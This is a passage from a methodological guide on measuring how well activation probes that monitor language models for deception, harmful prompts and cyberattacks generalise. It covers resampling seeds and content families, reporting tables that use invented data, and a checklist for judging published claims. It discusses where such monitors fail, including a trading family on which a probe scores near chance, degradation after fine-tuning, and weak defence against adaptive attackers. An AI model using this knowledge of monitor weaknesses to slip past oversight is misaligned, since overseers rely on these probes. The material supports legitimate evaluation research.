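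To compare two sets of models, the researcher uses the same rows for both. If the models come in pairs, such as an earlier and a later checkpoint of each run, both sets should also use the same drawn seeds. Otherwise, the researcher draws seeds separately for each set. The p-value for an improvement is the share of draws in which the difference between the sets has the wrong sign.

Pairing can make a small change detectable. Sellam and colleagues tested five BERT models after one million training steps and again after two million. Average accuracy on one task rose from 0.837 to 0.844. The two sets of resampled averages overlapped considerably, but the difference was positive in nearly every draw, giving a p-value below 0.001. That p-value is probably too low for five seeds, because if the extra training had no effect, all five models would still improve by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3%.

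Their study of gender bias shows why both seeds and examples need resampling. To reduce bias, they randomly swapped gendered pronouns in training text. They then compared 25 new models trained on this text from the start with 25 existing models given some extra training on it. The new models had a bias correlation about 0.06 lower. Resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132. A researcher who ignored the choice of occupations would therefore have reported strong evidence for a difference that may be due to chance.

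For the bias measure, Sellam and colleagues resampled the test's 60 occupations rather than its 720 sentences. One can treat content families the same way, drawing whole families in step 3 and keeping all the prompts in each. For AUROC, the simplest method is to calculate a score within each drawn family and then average the scores.

The researcher should resample the finished scores rather than repeat the leave-one-family-out procedure inside each draw. A draw usually contains some family twice, so refitting the probe could put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data.

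This adaptation works poorly with few families. Five families allow only 126 different draws, and none of them can include a family harder than the hardest one tested. The resampled standard error is also too small by a factor of √(4/5), or about 11%. If scores across families follow a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval from five families will contain the true average only about 85% of the time. An interval based on the t-distribution is safer because it accounts for the small number of families. With so few families, a report can also easily list each one's score.

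### Holding out models and datasets together

A crossed design also lets researchers test on combinations in which both factors are new. Suppose a researcher has a grid of 10 models and 5 content families, and holds out two models and one family. Of the 50 combinations, 32 are available for training, and only two have both a new model and a new family. The other 16 have only one new factor. They must stay out of the training data, but the researcher can use them to test each change separately.

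*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of split for a forecaster rather than a probe. The forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning a given language model on a given dataset will make a particular failure, such as sycophancy, more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. The test questions cover the five most capable models and a separate group of datasets, none of which appear in the training questions.

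The best forecaster had an AUROC of 0.801 on this test. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen models and datasets held out, AUROC stayed near 0.80, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky split. However, all the splits use the same 17 models and 32 datasets, and the types of failure in the test also appear in training.

The 426 test questions also fall into only a few groups. They cover five models and perhaps as few as six datasets, since each dataset can supply up to 80 questions. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset affects the outcome more than the model or the type of failure does, so the number of datasets probably limits the precision most. Their standard error is about 0.027, close to the 0.029 that a common formula gives for 426 independent questions, so the reported figure probably doesn't allow for this grouping.

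### Finding the largest source of variation

A crossed design can also show which factor matters most. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The study crossed four language models, 14 test sets, four text generators and two styles of generator prompt, which gave 448 learning curves of AUROC against the number of training examples. Checkervarty analysed 383 of these after excluding curves that were almost flat.

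Each curve has a level, the AUROC it is heading for, and a half-gain size, the number of examples that produces half the total improvement. The table gives the share of the variance in each that the different factors explain, using the logarithm of the half-gain size:

| Source of variation | Half-gain size | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 42–45% | 27% |
| Language model | 1–2% | 7–9% |
| Text generator | 3–5% | 0% |
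| Style of prompt | 0% | 6% |
| Interactions and noise | 51% | 59% |

Some shares are ranges because excluding the flat curves left the design unbalanced, so a factor's share depends on the order in which the factors enter the analysis. In a complete crossed design, the order wouldn't matter.

The test set explains more of the variation in half-gain size and in level than the other three factors combined. But 51% of the variation in half-gain size and 59% of the variation in level is left over. Chance differences between samples of training data account for 22 of those 51 percentage points and 12 of those 59. The rest probably includes large interactions, though imperfectly fitted curves may also contribute. If the interactions are large, the generator that works best on average may not be the best one for a particular test set.

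The shares also depend on which test sets the study includes. The generator explains 22–25% of the variance in half-gain size for the six instruction-following test sets alone, slightly more than the test set does, and 4% for the other eight. Excluding flat curves may hide some of the generator's effect, because most of those curves came from synthetic instruction data that never raised the probe above chance.

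A small pilot study can provide rough variances for planning a larger one. For a fixed budget, and ignoring interactions, the standard error is smallest when

F/S = [σ(family)/σ(seed)] × √(cost of a seed / cost of a family)

With the invented standard deviations of 0.10 for families and 0.01 for seeds, the best design has 10 families per seed if a new family and a new seed cost the same. If a fine-tuning run costs 100 times as much as writing and labelling a new family, the best design has 100 families per seed. A researcher who follows this rule should still run at least two or three seeds on the held-out families, because a pilot on familiar text could underestimate σ(seed) several-fold.

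## Reporting the results and judging a published claim

A researcher can report each test in its own table row, with the number of families, seeds or runs used to compute the score. The table below is an example with invented data, from a study in which a small neural network detects deception in one language model. The study has 1,000 prompts in five content families, with four scenarios per family. The researchers fine-tuned the model four times with different seeds and saved two checkpoints per run. Scores are AUROCs, "SD" is a standard deviation, and ranges are 95% intervals.

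| Test | What changed | What stayed fixed | Independent units | Score | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar families | Test prompts | Families, seeds, checkpoint | 200 prompts | 0.98 | 0.96–0.99, resampling prompts | 0.95 (trading) |
| Held out: roleplay | Family | Seeds, checkpoint | 1 family, 200 prompts | 0.93 | 0.89–0.96, resampling prompts | 0.88 (one scenario) |
| Held out: exams | Family | Seeds, checkpoint | 1 family, 200 prompts | 0.92 | 0.88–0.96, resampling prompts | 0.87 (one scenario) |
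| Held out: sales | Family | Seeds, checkpoint | 1 family, 200 prompts | 0.91 | 0.87–0.95, resampling prompts | 0.85 (one scenario) |
| Held out: medical advice | Family | Seeds, checkpoint | 1 family, 200 prompts | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94, resampling prompts | 0.84 (one scenario) |
| Held out: trading | Family | Seeds, checkpoint | 1 family, 200 prompts | 0.61 | 0.53–0.69, resampling prompts | 0.48 (one scenario) |
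| Split seed | Division of the prompts | Families, probe seed, language model | 1 set of prompts, split 20 ways | 0.98 | SD 0.01 across splits | 0.96 |
| Probe seed | Probe's starting weights | Families, split, language model | 10 probes | 0.98 | SD 0.003 across probes | 0.97 |
| Sampling seed | Model's replies and their labels | Prompts, language model | 5 batches of replies | 0.97 | SD 0.01 across batches | 0.96 |
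| Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning run, with the probe refitted | Families, base model, recipe | 4 runs | 0.97 | SD 0.02 across runs | 0.94 |
| Pretraining seed | Nothing | Everything | 1 run | Not tested | Unknown | Unknown |
| Later checkpoint, frozen probe | Checkpoint | Families, probe | 4 runs | 0.93 | SD 0.03 across runs | 0.89 |
| Later checkpoint, refitted probe | Checkpoint and probe | Families, probe recipe | 4 runs | 0.97 | SD 0.02 across runs | 0.95 |
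| New family and later checkpoint, frozen probe | Family and checkpoint | Probe | 5 families, 4 runs | 0.74 | SD 0.16 across families | 0.45 (trading) |
| New family and later checkpoint, refitted probe | Family, checkpoint and probe | Probe recipe | 5 families, 4 runs | 0.84 | SD 0.15 across families | 0.58 (trading) |

Counting independent units keeps a researcher from overstating the evidence. Twenty splits of one set of prompts count as one set, and eight checkpoints from four runs count as four runs. The table includes a row for pretraining, even though nobody ran that test, because a reader might otherwise assume that "four seeds" covered it.

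The text above such a table should give the probe's design, layer and token position, and explain how the researcher chose them. If the probe will raise alarms, the table should also give the share of positives caught and the false alarm rate at the threshold in use. The seed rows here use content families that were in the training data. Seeds can matter more on unfamiliar text, so a fuller table would repeat these rows for the held-out families.

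### What an average hides

The probe's mean AUROC across the five held-out families is 0.85, which seems respectable even though the probe is nearly useless on trading. Including the four seed tests raises the mean to 0.91, although the probe hasn't changed. A single "generalisation score" therefore depends on how many easy tests the researcher includes.

Overall accuracy also depends on how much weight each family gets. When Fomin held out HarmBench, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught only 42.8% of its prompts. But HarmBench supplies 400 of the benchmark's 105,034 prompts. If the probe had missed all of them, its overall accuracy of 81.8% would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. With equal weight for all 17 datasets, the average would have fallen by 2.5 points.

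Listing every family avoids the problem. If there are too many to list in the main text, the researcher can give the mean, the lowest score and the number of families below a threshold set in advance. The lowest score tends to fall as the number of families grows, and small families are more likely to have extreme scores by chance, so the researcher should report it with the family's name, size and interval.

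### What an error bar covers

The machine learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the data split or the initialisation. This rule is useful for probes because error bars that capture different sources of variation can support different conclusions about the same score. Recht (2025), however, quotes the rule in *standard error of what now* as part of what he calls "statistics creep".

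In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) fine-tuned a small language model 36 times, twice on each of 18 datasets, and trained classifiers to recognise which of five domains, such as medicine or code, the training data came from. One classifier used summary statistics of the changes to the model's weights. With each dataset held out in turn, it was right 41.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Resampling the 36 models gave a 95% interval of 25.0% to 58.3%, which excludes 20%. Resampling the 18 datasets, with both models from each dataset kept together, gave 19.4% to 63.9%, which includes it. Rane therefore doesn't treat this result as established.

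Rane later added a third model for each dataset. The interval from resampling models narrowed by 22%, but the interval from resampling datasets narrowed by only 8%, because there were still 18 datasets.

Very large test sets can produce very small error bars. Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 on held-out datasets has a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. This interval reflects uncertainty about which prompts were in the 17 datasets, so it doesn't predict the score on a new dataset. The AUROC of David and colleagues' linear probe had a standard deviation of 0.0001 across random folds but 0.164 across the seven held-out datasets that contain both classes. The spread across folds alone doesn't show how much the score could change on a new dataset.

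The "±" sign is also ambiguous. If ten seeds have a standard deviation of 0.003, the number after the sign could be that standard deviation, the standard error of the mean (about 0.001) or the half-width of a 95% interval for the mean (about 0.002). The University of Edinburgh course notes *error bars* recommend the standard deviation for showing how far a new fit will typically fall from the average. They also warn that an error bar based on the test set alone doesn't indicate whether the method would work as well if someone trained the model again.

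### Wording the claim

A good claim names what the researcher varied, how much, and what stayed the same. Here are three overstated sentences about the invented study, each with a version that the table supports:

| Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|
| The probe generalises (0.98 ± 0.003 over ten seeds). | On new prompts from five familiar families, AUROC averaged 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across ten initialisations of the probe. The data split and the language model stayed fixed. |
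| The probe transfers to unseen domains (mean AUROC 0.85). | With each of five families held out in turn, AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93 on four of them and 0.61 on trading. These tests used one checkpoint of one model. |
| The probe is robust to further training (AUROC 0.97). | On familiar families, a probe refitted at the later checkpoint had an average AUROC of 0.97 over four fine-tuning runs. The frozen probe had 0.93, and 0.74 when the family was also new. |

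The supported versions are longer, but they can still fit in a title or abstract. For example, "the probe worked on four of five new families" can replace "the probe generalises". The past tense also helps, because "works" implies that the probe will succeed on cases nobody has tested.

A paper can also overstate the range of models its result covers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model needs a tool for a task, using 900 training tasks and 2,250 test tasks. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models, which the paper presents as confirmation that the information is present regardless of model family or size. The phrase "in all six models tested" would be just as informative and wouldn't extend the result to untested models.

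Rane interprets a perfect score more carefully. A classifier that used activations always identified which dataset a model had been fine-tuned on if its training data included another model fine-tuned on that dataset with a different seed. Rane points out that this doesn't show that the classifier recognises domains. On datasets missing from its training data, it identified the correct domain 61.1% of the time.

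### How earlier papers tested robustness

Stacey and colleagues, who built the ProbeDrift framework, also surveyed 16 papers from 2024 onwards on probes that predict how reliable a language model's answers are. Three of the papers included no test on data unlike the training data. No two of the other 13 used the same combination of test datasets, so their claims of robustness are hard to compare.

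The survey distinguishes three types of shift: holding out one dataset from a varied collection, training on a single dataset from the same task, and training only on other tasks. Stacey and colleagues report that 54% of the papers tested only one type, but their table lists six of the 13 papers (46%) as testing one type and seven as testing two. None of the 13 tested all three.

They also report that 61% of the papers omitted a strong supervised baseline, which they define as a simple probe on a middle layer, and that 46% omitted a strong unsupervised baseline, such as the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. Both figures match the table.

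In seven of the papers in the table, the new method beat every baseline it was compared with on unfamiliar data, but none of the seven included both kinds of strong baseline. The only paper that included both doesn't report such a win. The seven methods could plausibly have lost to a baseline that was left out, since in ProbeDrift the model's output probabilities beat most probes on unfamiliar datasets with short answers.

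Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both small and large shifts, reusing test sets from earlier papers, and publishing more failures. Their full evaluation took over 10,000 GPU-hours, so they also offer a lighter version with three test datasets and two types of shift. The average difference between its scores and the full version's was up to 0.093, depending on the setting. That difference is small compared with a score of 0.6 but large compared with the near-zero scores many probes had on long answers, so the lighter version is better for finding large failures than for ranking weak probes.

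### A checklist for readers

A reader can check a published claim in the following order, starting with the faults that take the least work to find:

1. Find what changed between training and testing: the content, a seed, the checkpoint, or several of these.
2. Check that each error bar has a label saying what varied and whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval.
3. Count the independent families, runs or models behind each number.
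4. Look for the lowest score as well as the average.
5. If the language model changed, find out whether the researchers froze the probe or refitted it.
6. Read how they chose the layer, the threshold and the seed they report.
7. Compare the probe with simple baselines, such as a classifier that uses only the wording.
8. Search the data for near-copies and shared source items on both sides of the split.
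9. Think of a cue that all the families share, then remove it and test the probe again.

For the first four steps, a reader usually needs only the abstract and the main results. Steps 5 to 7 require the methods section, step 8 requires the data, and step 9 requires both the data and the language model. A reader can often stop early. For example, if a paper claims that a probe works on new topics but its tests varied only the seed, near-copies in the data hardly matter because the tests don't support the claim anyway.

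Fomin's abstract does well on the first step. It states that the held-out dataset is never used in training, so the claim concerns new datasets, and it makes no claim about seeds or checkpoints. It reports ranges but no error bars. The drop in AUROC ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 points across language models, and the drop in accuracy ranges from 1 to 25 points across datasets.

The sentence giving that second range opens with "Across four LLMs", but the figures of 1 to 25 points come from six datasets on only one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. The abstract also gives only the size of the drops, so readers have to go to the results to learn that the probe detected 42.8% of HarmBench.

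For step 5, Fomin trained new probes for each model, although "across four LLMs" could suggest that one probe worked on all of them. The abstract doesn't cover the choice of layer or any baselines, so steps 6 and 7 require the full paper. There, Fomin also describes a search for near-duplicates between datasets, which helps with step 8.

The weakest claim, the last in the abstract, is that giving less weight to dataset-specific features makes explanations of the probe's decisions more reliable. The method demotes those features by design, and Fomin leaves testing whether people judge the new explanations to be better for future work. The main claim is well supported, because scores on held-out datasets were lower than scores with random folds in all four models.

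### Objections to reporting the tests separately

One complaint is that the boundaries between families are arbitrary. Each jailbreak dataset could count as its own family, or all of them could belong to one. There is often no right answer, and the choice can change the result. *GRADE* (2026), which represents the runs of AI agents as graphs and fits a probe to that representation, reports an AUC of 0.590 on a corpus called SWE-Gym when only that corpus was left out of training, and 0.343 when the whole family of related corpora was left out.

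It is best to report results for both the narrow and the wider hold-out. If they agree, the choice of family boundary matters little, and if they differ, the comparison shows how closely the training data must resemble the test data. The wider hold-out also leaves less training data, and *GRADE* acknowledges that this alone could explain a failure. A researcher can check this by holding out the narrow family again and removing enough unrelated data to make the training set as small as it was for the wider hold-out.

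Overlap in the data can determine which benchmarks must be held out together. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests probes that detect whether a video model has seen enough evidence to answer a question. Two of its benchmarks share 221 videos, so holding out only one would leave some of the same footage in training. The study therefore removes both together. It also finds that dropping one unusual benchmark changes the AUROC on each of the other four by at most 0.019.

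Cost is a more serious obstacle for model seeds, because hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a large language model ten times to test a probe. But a researcher with one model can limit the claim to that model, for example "in this release of the model, the probe detected deception in four of five new families". Repeated runs of a small model can suggest how much the seed matters, though the spread may differ in a larger model. Rane could afford to fine-tune 36 models because each had only 0.8 billion parameters.

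A company whose monitor serves only one model has little use for most of the seed rows, but it still needs the rows for new content and later checkpoints. Kramár and colleagues track nine error rates for their cyberattack probes, four for false alarms and five for missed attacks. Four of the nine concern kinds of data absent from training: long samples of ordinary traffic, long attacks, known jailbreaks and attacks generated by automated red teaming.

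Results from other models don't reliably predict how much a probe's performance will drop after an update. For instance, a frozen probe from Liu and colleagues held up well over a long stretch of pretraining, but many of Duan's got clearly worse after LoRA fine-tuning. The company should therefore repeat the tests in the frozen and refitted rows before each release, using both familiar and held-out content families.

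Held-out families may still differ greatly from the data a probe is used on, as Fomin notes about his own method. If the datasets in a benchmark were all built in a similar way, holding one out will understate the drop in performance in deployment. If they are unlike real traffic, the error could go in either direction. Researchers should state this limitation next to the held-out scores.

The share of positive examples can by itself greatly change how many of a probe's alarms are real. About 47% of Fomin's prompts are malicious. Suppose a probe catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. On data with Fomin's mix, about 99% of its alarms would be real attacks. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 8% would be, with the same AUROC and error rates.

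Testing on deployment data is the only direct solution, and it is easier for false alarms than for missed attacks. Labelling 1,000 harmless requests from real traffic is enough to measure a false alarm rate of 1% with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. But if one request in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten attacks. Kramár and colleagues included user traffic, with personal information removed, among their harmless prompts, and used purpose-built attacks to estimate how many attacks the probe would miss. Those attacks can't represent everything real attackers will try, and the team reports that its methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.
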